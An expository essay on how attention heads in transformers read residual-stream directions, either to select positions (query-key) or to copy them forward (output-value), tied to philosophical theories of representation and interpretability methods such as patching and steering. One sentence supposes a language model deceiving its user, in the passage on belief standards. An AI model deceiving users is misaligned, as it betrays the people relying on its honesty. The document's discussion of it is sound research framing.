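# Two ways an attention head reads a direction: to decide where to attend, and to copy it forward

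## How an attention head reads the residual stream

An attention head is the part of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, that carries information from one place in a text to another. For example, the next word in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary". Some head at the end of the sentence has to attend to the position of "Mary" rather than to either "John", and copy the name forward. One vector inside the model affects which name the head attends to, and another represents the name it copies. Does the head use both vectors in the same sense?

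The sentence comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which generated many like it to study GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, so it has a reliable process to study. GPT-2 small has few enough parts to keep track of, and its heads share their basic design with those of much larger models.

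### Positions, the stream and directions

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them for GPT-2). Each token occupies one position. At every position the model keeps a running vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, and these vectors make up the residual stream. The vector starts as the sum of two others, one for the token and one for its place in the sequence. Then come the layers. GPT-2 small has twelve, and each contains twelve attention heads and a further block, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so the vector at position $i$ is always an exact sum:

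$$x_i = \text{emb}(t_i) + \text{pos}(i) + \sum_c \Delta_c(i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is what the earlier component $c$ added to the stream at that position. After the last layer, another matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to predict it next.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them cancels it, so a position accumulates information about much more than its own token. Halfway through the network, the vector at "store" may well carry information about the two names before it. Attention heads must have put it there, because they are the only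 components that move information between positions. In models of this type, they move it only from earlier positions to later ones.

Researchers mostly look for such information in the form of directions. A direction is a vector $d$ in the same 768-dimensional space, and its strength at a position is the dot product $d \cdot x_i$, which measures how far the stream extends along it. If that strength varies with some property, such as whether the token is a name or which token came before, then the direction carries information about the property. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, a reference work for people who reverse-engineer these networks, gives a reason to expect models to store information this way. Most of what a model can do to its vectors is add them and multiply them by matrices, and those operations pick out directions easily. This is a working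 hypothesis, and some properties may not fit it. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Models appear to use this extra room, which is called superposition, but doing so causes some interference between directions.

### Four matrices and two circuits

A head consists of four matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, each 768 by 64 in GPT-2 small. The first three compress the stream from 768 numbers to 64. They give a query $q_i = W_Q^T x_i$ at the position the head writes to, and a key $k_j = W_K^T x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V^T x_j$ at every position it might draw on. The match between a query and a key is the attention score:

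$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}} = \frac{x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^T$$

The width of the head, $d_{head}$, is 64 here, so the divisor is 8. An operation called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

Softmax makes the attention weights sum to 1, so raising one position's score lowers the weights of the others. Suppose a head at the final "to" could attend to only three positions, with scores of 3, 1 and 0. The weights would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the second score rose to 3, the first position's weight would fall to 0.49, even though its own score hadn't changed. Raising all three scores by the same amount would leave the weights the same.

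What the head finally adds to the stream at position $i$ is a weighted sum over the positions it attended to:

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V^T$$

The receiving position's vector, $x_i$, enters this sum through the weights $A_{ij}$, and also as one of the $x_j$ when the head attends to its own position. Given these weights, what arrives from position $j$ depends only on $x_j$ and $W_{OV}$. Elhage and colleagues used this fact to divide a head into two circuits, a division that is now standard. The query-key circuit, $W_{QK}$, determines where the head attends, and the output-value circuit, $W_{OV}$, determines what it writes forward from the positions it attends to. A head can therefore read a direction through its queries or keys to select positions, or through its values to copy the direction forward. "Copy" is a loose word here, since $W_{OV}$ can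 turn one direction into quite another.

Elhage and colleagues defend the division with a thought experiment. Suppose we run a model once, record every attention weight, and then run it again with those attention weights fixed. In a model without MLPs, and leaving aside some rescaling, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, because the first run already determined where each head attends.

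They also found an error that the division makes unavoidable. Some heads in their one-layer models attend to an earlier word and use it to predict the next one. If such a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This is because the current word, "in" or "at", can change only how strongly the head attends to "keep", not what the head copies from it. These were toy models, with two layers at most and no MLPs, but the algebra of a single head is the same in a full-sized transformer.

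### How little of the stream a head can read

$W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are each 768 by 768 matrices with nearly 590,000 entries. Each is the product of two matrices with a shared inner dimension of 64, so its rank, the number of independent directions it can respond to, is at most 64. A head's queries therefore depend on a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream, one twelfth of its dimensions, and changing the stream in any direction perpendicular to that subspace leaves them unchanged. The keys and the values each have their own subspace. In other models, a head's width ranges from around a tenth to a hundredth of the stream's, according to Elhage and colleagues.

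In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, a study of model weights, Richard Wang (2026; not Kevin Wang, first author of the Mary and John paper) notes that the effective rank of these matrices is often far smaller than 64. Wang also points out that $W_K$ can respond strongly to a direction without affecting the attention scores, if nothing on the query side of the head matches the result. Finding out what a head can select on therefore requires examining the product $W_{QK}$, not just $W_K$.

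Finding a direction in the stream is therefore only weak evidence that a particular head uses it. One head may read the direction through its values while another head in the same layer cannot read it at all.

Researchers can sometimes identify which directions a head selects on. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents a method for splitting a head's query and key spaces into small subspaces with recognisable meanings, and applies it to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Some of the subspaces it isolates are for the semantic category of a word, and others are for binding, meaning which items in a prompt belong together. Because the attention score is linear in the query, the method can also divide a score into the contributions from each subspace.

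Two details complicate the formulas, but the head still reads directions in the same two ways. First, the model normalises the stream before a head reads it. Richard Wang shows that most of this step can be folded into the head's matrices, leaving a single number per position that scales everything the head reads there. Second, many models since GPT-2 represent word order by rotating queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. The score before the usual division becomes $q_i^T R(i-j)\, k_j$, so the same two vectors can match well at one distance and badly at another.

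### How one head reads another's output

Heads in later layers read a stream that earlier heads have written to. Two heads compose when the earlier head's output makes up a significant part of what the later head reads. This can happen in three ways, one for each of a head's inputs.

- In query composition, the earlier output enters the later head's queries and changes where that head attends from a given position.
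- In key composition, it enters the keys and changes how strongly a given position attracts the later head's attention.
- In value composition, it enters the values and changes what the later head carries away from a position it attends to.

The *Explainer & Glossary* illustrates queries, keys and values with the phrase "The Eiffel Tower is located in". An earlier component might mark the final "in" as a place where a location should follow, and a later head's query could use that mark. Another component might mark "Tower" as the end of a proper noun, which would serve as a key. The head could copy the information that the tower is in Paris, already present in the stream at "Tower", to "in" as a value. These examples are hypothetical and do not come from measurements.

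The first two kinds come straight out of the score. Split the stream at each position into the earlier head's contribution $w$ and everything else, $\bar{x}$, so that $x_i = \bar{x}_i + w_i$. Multiplying out gives four terms:

$$\sqrt{d_{head}}\; s_{ij} = \bar{x}_i^T W_{QK}\bar{x}_j + \bar{x}_i^T W_{QK} w_j + w_i^T W_{QK}\bar{x}_j + w_i^T W_{QK} w_j$$

The first term does not involve the earlier head. The second is key composition and the third is query composition, and the two can occur together. In the fourth, the earlier head contributes to both the query and the key. Richard Wang proves that this term vanishes if either key composition or query composition is absent.

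Value composition chains two output-value circuits into the product $W_{OV}^{later} W_{OV}^{earlier}$ without affecting the attention score. Elhage and colleagues point out that the pair behaves like a single "virtual" head with its own attention pattern. Query and key composition do not reduce to a single head in this way.

### Patching

All of these products come from the weights, so they show which connections a model could use. Researchers learn which ones matter for a particular sentence by intervening on the model as it runs. In activation patching, an experimenter runs the model on two inputs, then reruns it on the first with one activation, such as a head's output, replaced by its value from the second. If the answer changes, that activation affected it. For the Mary and John sentences, Wang and colleagues tracked the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which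 averaged 3.56 before any intervention.

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it. Path patching, which the same paper introduced, limits the swap to one route, from a sending head to a chosen receiver such as the queries of a later head. The experimenter records all activations on both inputs, then runs the first input with the sender's output swapped and every other head frozen, and records the resulting queries at the receiver. A last run inserts those queries and recomputes everything after them. The receiver can also be a head's keys or values, so path patching is well suited to distinguishing what a head reads to decide where to attend from what it reads to copy. A patch can reveal only the effects of what differs between the two inputs. Wang and colleagues built their second input from the same sentence template with three unrelated names, so their patches did not test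 anything that depends on the grammar alone.

### Why the difference matters

The two kinds of reading bear on whether language models have beliefs. Some proposed tests for whether a model believes a statement require an internal state that varies with the statement's truth, and also require the rest of the model to use that state. A direction affects later parts of the network even if it only steers a later head's attention, or if a head only copies it from one position to another. Philosophers call the part of a system whose job depends on using a representation the consumer of that representation. Whether either effect is the kind of use these tests require depends on what makes a mechanism a consumer.

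## What makes a mechanism a consumer of a representation

The notion of a consumer comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who has been developing a biological theory of representation since the 1980s. On her account, a representation is a sign that stands between two mechanisms which evolution or learning has fitted to work together. The producer makes the sign and the consumer responds to it. When a beaver senses danger, for example, it slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive for cover. Both mechanisms can also be inside a single animal. When something small and dark moves past a frog, the frog's visual system produces a signal, and the mechanism that shoots out the frog's tongue consumes that signal.

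The consumer also helps determine what the sign means. Diving wastes a beaver's energy unless there is danger nearby, so the splash means danger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, the content of a sign, for Millikan, is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the normal way. "Normal" here means how consumers of that kind did the job on the occasions that explain why they still exist. Tongue-darting mechanisms survived because they caught food, so the frog's signal means food, even though any small, dark, moving thing can set it off.

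### Alarm calls and muscle contractions

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates the idea with vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up for the eagle call and look down for the snake call. In Papineau's general scheme, a consumer responds to a sign $R$ with a behaviour $B$, and the consumer's purpose is to achieve an end $E$. $R$ then represents $C$, the condition that ensures that $B$ brings about $E$. For the eagle call, $B$ is looking up, $E$ is survival and $C$ is the presence of an eagle.

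In this scheme, a call's meaning doesn't depend on what usually causes it, so a sign can be wrong most of the time and still have a definite content. Suppose that vervets are so cautious that clouds and low-flying aeroplanes prompt most of their eagle calls. Papineau argues that the call still means "eagle", because looking up benefits a monkey only on the few occasions when there really is an eagle. Similarly, the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, although very few of them ever do.

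Millikan gives the producer a larger role than this, and she rejects the common reading of her view on which consumers alone fix content. In later work she argues that a sign also carries information about its content when its producer is working normally. If she is right, what earlier layers of a language model respond to when they write a direction is evidence about its content, as is what later layers do with it.

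On her account, not every effect counts as consumption. When the biceps contracts, the forearm bones move, but they don't have one function when the muscle contracts and another when it relaxes. The contraction therefore has no consumer and represents nothing.

A consumer can be a small part of a larger system, with its own function. Papineau points out that a heart can pump perfectly well while the lungs fail to oxygenate the blood. Similarly, one stage of vision detects edges and a later stage assembles them into objects. The first stage's signals represent edges because the later stage treats them in ways that suit edges. The later stage is a consumer even though its whole function is to make further representations. This is encouraging for anyone looking for consumers in a language model, where nearly every component only writes vectors for others to read.

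This is in slight tension with another of Papineau's claims. If each sign got its meaning from a further sign that interpreted it, there would be an endless regress. Papineau stops the regress by holding that to interpret a sign is to act on it, with no further thought necessary. A chain of internal consumers should then end in something that acts. A mechanism that only passes a sign along may count as a consumer, if it does at all, because of another consumer further down the chain.

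### Sparks and hormones

Critics object that the requirement of a producer and a consumer is too easy to meet. In a flintlock pistol, pulling the trigger drives a flint against steel, and the spark ignites the powder. The flint and steel have the function of making a spark when someone pulls the trigger, and the powder has the function of exploding in response, so the spark has both a producer and a consumer. By Millikan's standard, the spark ought to represent that someone pulled the trigger, unless we exclude it merely because a pistol isn't alive.

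The philosopher Peter Schulte gives a biological example. When the blood becomes too concentrated, a brain region called the hypothalamus releases the hormone vasopressin, which makes the kidneys return more water to the blood. Suppose, for simplicity, that only one kind of stimulus releases the hormone and that nothing else makes the kidneys respond this way. Calling vasopressin a message about the state of the blood would not improve our explanation. High concentration causes the hormone's release, which causes the kidneys to retain water, and this causal chain already explains how the process works and why it sometimes fails.

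The objection is strong mainly because of this point about explanation. It is odd to call a spark a representation, but that alone would prove little, and some philosophers accept a liberal theory that counts such cases as representations.

A liberal theory applies too easily to neural networks. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, cites a complaint by the philosopher William Ramsey that researchers in this field call almost any state between a network's input and its output a representation. If every causal link between layers counted as consumption, we would learn nothing new by finding that a model consumes a particular direction.

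Schulte and others would tighten the theory by requiring the producer to detect the same thing through many different stimuli, as human vision recognises an object from different angles and in different light. Vasopressin fails that test, but so do some signs that look like clear representations. A honeybee that smells chrysanthemums in the hive may fly to where it has found them before. We can reasonably assume that only one mixture of chemicals produces the internal state that registers this scent, so the producer is about as simple as the one for vasopressin. The bee's response is much more complex, because it depends on a stored memory of where the flowers are, other things can prompt the same flight, and rewards can change what the bee does next time. This suggests looking for a stricter condition on the consumer.

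### Stricter conditions on the consumer

On one proposal, a receiver must be competent, meaning that it can use the signals it gets to extract rewards from its environment, and it must have some flexibility in how it responds to them. The activity of single neurons may carry plenty of statistical information about the outside world, but by this standard the signals between them are at best weakly meaningful, and genuine representation of the world needs a receiver on the scale of the whole organism. The same reasoning would count against single components of a language model.

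Flexibility could mean either of two things, and neither seems to be enough.

*One-many independence* is the ability to respond to the same sign in more than one way, depending on the rest of the situation. Silk trees show why this is a flawed test for a consumer. Two chemicals make their leaves fold at night and open by day by acting on potassium channels in the joint at the base of each leaf. Water follows the potassium into or out of the joint's cells, which swell or shrink and so move the leaf. Like the kidney case, this looks like plain chemistry. If the tree could also make a substance that kept the leaf open even when the leaf-closing chemical was plentiful, the joint would respond to the leaf-closing chemical in two ways, both in keeping with its function. Yet the joint would be no more active than before, and when the chemical did close the leaf, it would do so by the same steps.

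*Many-one independence* is the ability to produce the same behaviour in response to something other than the sign. This is a better test, because a behaviour that several inputs can trigger is less likely to be just the last step of one causal process. But if a second organ also monitored the blood and released a second hormone with the same effect on the kidneys, vasopressin would pass the test even though it worked the same way as before.

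What both tests miss is a division of labour inside the consumer. The *separate mechanisms condition* tries to capture it with two definitions:

- The minimal sensitive mechanism for a representation is the narrowest mechanism whose function involves behaving differently depending on whether the representation occurs.
- The minimal generative mechanism for a behaviour is the narrowest mechanism whose function is to generate an output that, in the right context, constitutes that behaviour.

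A representation meets the condition when its minimal sensitive mechanism is separate from the minimal generative mechanism for at least one behaviour it causes. Two mechanisms are separate if neither is a component of the other, though they may share parts.

In some ant species, a chemical alarm signal makes the ants rush towards its source. The minimal sensitive mechanism is presumably whatever detects the chemical and then stimulates the ant's motor system. The minimal generative mechanism is the motor system itself. The main evidence that the two are separate is that ants turn and run for many other reasons, with no alarm signal present. In the silk tree, the minimal sensitive mechanism is the array of potassium channels, and the minimal generative mechanism is the whole joint that moves the leaf. The channels are part of the joint, so the two mechanisms are not separate and the chemicals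 fail the condition. The spark and vasopressin fail it in much the same way.

When the mechanisms are separate, we have two things to explain. For example, we can explain how an ant runs without mentioning the alarm signal, but we need the signal to explain why the ant runs at the right time. With the kidneys, any explanation of how they come to retain water already includes the hormone, so calling the hormone a representation explains nothing more. The condition is meant to be sufficient for a sign with a producer and a consumer to be a representation, but a sign that fails it may still qualify on other grounds.

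The philosopher who proposed the condition is unsure how to apply it inside a brain. For example, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, can represent how rewarding a possible outcome would be. A network of prefrontal regions combines these outcome values with information about which actions lead to which outcomes to compute a value for each action. Motor areas then carry out the action with the highest value. It is unclear whether the outcome values meet the condition.

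Whether the outcome values meet the condition depends on which behaviour we take them to cause. If the behaviour is the calculation of action values, they probably fail, because a single subsystem takes in the outcome values and produces the action values, with no obvious way to divide it. If the behaviour is what the person finally does, they pass, because one system selects the action and another performs it. The proposal leans towards the second reading, partly because it satisfies the condition, but this is weak support when the question was whether the condition fits the brain. The same choice arises in a transformer, where a component's behaviour could be the vector it writes to the residual stream or the token the model then predicts.

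### Criteria for neural networks

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adapts these ideas to language models by cutting a network in two. The cut could fall at the residual stream of one position after a certain layer. Everything before it is the upstream system, which plays the part of the producer, and everything after it is the downstream system. A pattern of activations at the cut represents a property, such as a word's part of speech, if three criteria hold:

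- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher who suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. The suggestion makes sense only if some internal state can stand for "verb", later processing relies on that state, and the state can be mistaken. Harding counts an activation as mistaken when it leads the downstream system to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. The model then usually does worse at its task.

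Harding's account fits Millikan's picture, with the downstream system as the consumer. But that system includes everything after the cut, so evidence of use shows that something later in the network relies on the information without showing which component. Harding offers the three criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

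Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask the narrower question of when an internal state is enough like a belief to deserve the name. They are looking for some way in which a model tags sentences as true or false internally and then relies on the tags in working out what to output. Their four criteria all come in degrees:

- *Accuracy*: the tags are mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
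- *Coherence*: the tags are logically consistent and do not change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading the tags works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model tends to rely on the tags, in a role appropriate for belief, to determine its output.

Without the criterion of use, a tag might be only a pattern that an outside observer can find. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing for use by changing the tag. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If an experimenter shifted its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then recommended a newspaper, that would be evidence that the model was using the belief.

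They concede that belief is harder to test in this way than grammar is. If we change a model's internal state for "People" from plural to singular, we expect "is" to become more likely as the next word and "are" less likely. We can't predict the effects of changing a belief as simply, because they depend on other things, such as the model's goals. A model trying to deceive its user would benefit from true beliefs as much as an honest one would, but it would use them very differently.

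Neuroscientists have a similar problem in telling what a brain uses from what it merely contains. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four properties that an internal state might have: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, the information is in a usable format, and the system actually uses it. Researchers often test for a usable format with a linear probe, a simple separate model used to read the information from the state. A successful probe shows that the information is there in a form that later processing could use, but not that any later process does use it.

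Showing that a system uses information takes more than showing that it carries the information, and usually requires an intervention. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is moving, many parts of its nervous system carry information about the motion. Interfering with one of them, the visual area MT, changes the monkey's judgement, which is evidence that the monkey uses the information there.

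Baker and colleagues also distinguish two senses of actual use. A state may affect what the system outwardly does, or it may affect other subsystems without any visible result, as when a person keeps something in mind but never ends up acting on it. The second sense is easier to satisfy, but a researcher who claims it has to know, or assume, how the system divides into parts. This is easier for interpretability researchers than for neuroscientists, because a transformer's design specifies its heads and layers, although its functional parts may not follow the same boundaries.

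Neither sense settles what a state represents. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto. Someone could use it to soak up spilled milk, and it would change the floor, but that change would have nothing to do with the streets on the map. Yetman therefore requires that the system be able to condition its behaviour on the state in a way relevant to the state's content. To establish this, a patch has to change the model's output in the way one would expect if the direction meant what the experimenter thinks it means.

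Yetman also thinks it is a mistake to tie representation to success. A traveller who always lines up the map's compass backwards will reliably get lost, but is still using a map. This is a good objection to any test that only checks whether a model's answers improve. It seems less damaging to Millikan's account, which is based on a consumer's history, because a habit of getting lost is unlikely to have lasted.

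### Training in place of natural selection

Millikan's examples all have an evolutionary history, which a language model lacks. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training can take its place. Training adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its errors in predicting text, and it tends to preserve arrangements of weights that help. An arrangement's function is then the part it played in reducing error. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that mutations are random, while training changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the error. They do not think this difference matters, because either process gives a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

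This has some precedent. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists philosophers who derive functions from learning, conditioning and selection among neural connections, but it reports no agreement on how far to extend the idea.

Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that a theory requiring functions to come from evolution would have trouble with language models. They compare the problem to Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has the right internal organisation but no history, so on the classical theory his states represent nothing. The philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that this is true when Swampman first forms, but holds that his states could acquire content as he learned from feedback. If so, functions can come from learning as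 well as from evolution.

The "stochastic parrots" argument of Emily Bender and colleagues raises a more direct doubt about training. Developers train a language model to predict the next word, so one might conclude that its internal states serve only to predict words, not to represent anything in the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that keeping track of the world can be a means of predicting text about it. This is a reasonable answer for a model as a whole, but it leaves open what any particular component is for. Harding also notes that current models go through several stages of training with different objectives. A component that developed because it helped predict web pages may later contribute to something else.

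### Four questions to ask of a mechanism

These accounts differ on how much a consumer has to do, but together they suggest four questions to ask about any mechanism that reads a direction.

1. **Does the mechanism's behaviour depend causally on the direction?** Every account requires at least this, and patching can test it. It is a low bar, since the bones of the forearm depend causally on the biceps.
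2. **Does its success depend on the direction being accurate?** To answer this, we need some view of what the mechanism's job is. The forearm bones fail here, while the gunpowder and the kidneys pass.
3. **Can it respond in more than one way?** The same strength of the direction should be able to lead to different responses, depending on what else is in the stream. The honeybee can do this with a scent, and the kidneys, in the simplified case, cannot do it with vasopressin.
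4. **Is what registers the direction separate from what produces the response?** Flexibility does not guarantee this. The imaginary silk tree can respond to its leaf-closing chemical in two ways without any such separation, while an ant may have the separation even if it always answers the alarm by rushing to the source.

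## What selection and copying each do to a direction

To put these questions to an attention head, we need to know how its output changes when a direction in the stream gets stronger. Suppose the vector at each position $j$ changes by a small amount $dx_j$. The head's output at position $i$ is a sum of products, each an attention weight times a transformed stream vector, so the product rule of calculus splits the change in two:

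$$d\,\text{out}_i = \underbrace{\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, dx_j}_{\text{copying}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j dA_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j}_{\text{selection}}$$

In the copying term, the attention weights stay where they were, and the change itself goes forward through $W_{OV}$. In the selection term, the vectors stay the same and the head takes more of some and less of others. Differentiating softmax gives the change in the weights:

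$$dA_{ij} = A_{ij}\Big(ds_{ij} - \sum_k A_{ik}\, ds_{ik}\Big)$$

The sum inside the brackets is the average change in score, weighted by attention. A position therefore gains weight only if its score rises by more than this average. The scores change through the query, the key or both:

$$\sqrt{d_{head}}\; ds_{ij} = dx_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j + x_i^T W_{QK}\, dx_j$$

These formulas hold the normalisation before the head fixed and leave out the product of the two changes, which is negligible when both are small.

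The selection term is the attention-weighted covariance, across positions, between the changes in score and the values. *Echo* (2026), a paper on an alternative to standard attention, derives this form for changes to the query. A covariance is zero if either quantity is constant, so selection has no effect if every score changes by the same amount or if every value is the same.

### What survives each kind of reading

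Copying is linear. If a direction $d$ becomes twice as strong at position $j$, the head writes twice as much of $W_{OV}d$ at position $i$. $W_{OV}$ is the same for every text, so a later component that reads $W_{OV}d$ gets the original strength of $d$, scaled by the attention weight. The direction is lost only if $W_{OV}$ maps it to zero or the head barely attends to position $j$.

Selection preserves much less information about a direction than copying does. If $d$ enters the query with strength $c$, it adds $c\, d^T W_{QK}\, x_j / \sqrt{d_{head}}$ to the score of position $j$, which is a single number for each pair of positions. Two unrelated directions that add the same numbers have the same effect on the head, so its output contains no information about which one was in the query.

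A query direction also has no effect on its own. It adds nothing to the score of a key that doesn't match it, and if it adds the same amount to every score, softmax cancels it. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) gives the exact condition: a vector $r$ added to the query changes the attention weights only if $r \cdot (k_j - k_{j'})$ is nonzero for some pair of keys. The paper studies steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. Luo et al. used a vector meant to make answers more truthful and added it only to the queries. When they removed from it the directions along which the keys varied most, the steering largely stopped working, even when those directions accounted for only 20% of the variance in the keys.

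The derivation above covers small changes, but Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, prove a version for changes of any size. A vector added to every value appears in the head's output as itself, because the attention weights sum to one. A vector added to every key changes nothing. A vector $q$ added to the query changes the ratio between any two weights by an exponential factor:

$$\frac{A'_{ij}}{A'_{ij'}} = \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ij'}} \exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot (k_j - k_{j'})}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}\right)$$

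The proof leaves out the position-dependent rotation that many models apply. With rotation, the result about keys still holds if the vector is added after the keys are rotated, but not in general if it is added before.

Whatever the query, the attention weights are positive and sum to one, so the head's output is always a weighted average of the vectors $W_{OV}x_j$. Selection can only change how these vectors are mixed, which is also why one-layer models make the "keep … in bay" error.

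### A worked example

Suppose a head can attend to two positions, and its output-value circuit turns their stream vectors into $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. If the two positions have equal scores, the weights are 0.5 each and the output is $(0.5, 0.5)$. If the query then gains a direction that matches the first key and adds 2 to its score, the first weight rises to $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$, the second falls to 0.12, and the output becomes $(0.88, 0.12)$.

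That output does not contain the query direction. A later layer receives a lot of the first value and a little of the second, and it would receive the same mix if a different query direction had added the 2, or if the first key had changed instead.

The small-change formula overestimates this effect. With an average score change of 1, it predicts that the first weight will rise by $0.5 \times (2 - 1) = 0.5$, to 1, but the weight actually rises to 0.88. For an increase of 0.1 instead of 2, it gives 0.525, which is correct to three decimal places. Softmax also flattens out as it approaches its limits. A second increase of 2 would raise the weight only from 0.88 to 0.98, so the effect of a direction depends on how concentrated the attention already is. Quick methods that estimate the effect of a patch from slopes alone can therefore be inaccurate. *AtP* (2024) reports that such estimates produce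 many false negatives when attention is saturated, especially among queries and keys. To correct this, it recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the linear estimate only for the rest of the model.

Suppose the stream at the first position also contains a direction of strength $c$, which the output-value circuit copies into a new third coordinate. The first value is then $(1, 0, c)$ and the second is $(0, 1, 0)$. With the query direction present, the output is $(0.88, 0.12, 0.88c)$. A strength of 1 is copied as 0.88, a strength of 3 as 2.64 and a strength of −1 as −0.88, so the copy preserves sign and relative size. Without the query direction, the third coordinate would be $0.5c$, so selection also affects how strongly the direction is copied.

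If both values are instead $(1, 0)$, with the third coordinate left out, the output is $(1, 0)$ whether the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.88 and 0.12. A change in a head's attention pattern is therefore not enough to show that a direction affected anything later in the model. Whether it did can vary between input sentences, depending on what is at the positions the head attends to.

### When one head reads a direction both ways

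The key and value computed at position $j$ can both read a direction there, and when a head attends to its own position, the query can too. Luo and colleagues chose to steer queries partly because adding a vector to the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and MLP outputs at once.

The example shows what can happen when both circuits respond. Let the direction of strength $c$ at the first position also match the query, so that it adds $2c$ to the first score as well as $c$ to the third coordinate of the value. With the scores otherwise equal, the third coordinate of the output becomes the following:

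| Strength $c$ | Weight on the first position | Amount copied |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.96 |

The head passes the direction on almost in full when the direction's value is strongly positive, and mostly blocks it when the value is negative. For very small changes in that value, the total effect is the sum of a copying effect and a selection effect. For larger changes, the two multiply, and there is no unique way to divide the total between them.

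Heads in trained models may often work like this. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues compared two ways of breaking an attention layer into interpretable features. One learned the features together with the attention patterns that move them, while the other learned the features first, with no information about attention. The jointly learned features were easier to interpret and in most cases reproduced the layer more accurately, which suggests that where a head attends and what it moves are coupled. They ask readers to treat these results like preliminary experiments described at a lab meeting. The algebraic split holds in any case, but it doesn't guarantee that a model uses the two circuits for separate purposes.

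### Freezing the attention weights

The most direct way to separate the two readings is to freeze the attention weights, as Elhage and colleagues do in a thought experiment, and then change the direction. Any effect that remains does not depend on a change in attention. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) added a direction at every position and found that freezing all the attention scores reduced its effect by only 8.83%. The small reduction may partly reflect the design, since adding the same vector to every key does not change the attention weights.

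Some widely used tools have this freezing built in. *Circuit Tracing* introduced a method for producing attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model arrived at a particular output. A graph's nodes are features, and its edges show how much one feature influenced another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the graphs hold attention patterns fixed so that these influences are linear and therefore well defined. As a result, a graph shows what a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. If the answer to a prompt is a name that appeared earlier, the graph correctly shows a strong edge from the name to the answer, but not how the model picked that name. Jermyn and colleagues make the same point about multiple-choice questions, where the whole problem is choosing which option to attend to.

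If a head uses a direction only to decide where to attend, a graph with frozen attention has no edge for that use. This seriously biases a search for everything that depends on the direction, because the graph includes heads that copy it but omits heads that only select with it.

### Patching queries, keys and values one at a time

Patching can avoid this bias, because an experimenter can replace a head's queries, keys or values without changing the other two. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that takes images and text. They showed the model a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked questions like "What is the letter inside the star?"

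They copied activations from a source run into a target run that had a different image and a different question. They chose the pairs so that each kind of information a patch might carry would lead to a different letter. For example, the source question might be about a heart and the target question about a star. If a patch carries over only the request, the model should give the letter inside the heart in the target image. If it carries over only the layout, the model should go to the panel where the source image has its star and give the letter that the target image has there.

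They patched attention heads at the word that names the shape, using small sets of heads chosen on separate examples:

| Copied from the source run | Letter the model gave, read from the target image | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The one inside its own heart | 81.0% |
| Keys of the image | The one in the panel where the source has its star | 83.1% |
| Queries and keys | The one in the panel where the source has its heart | 95.0% |
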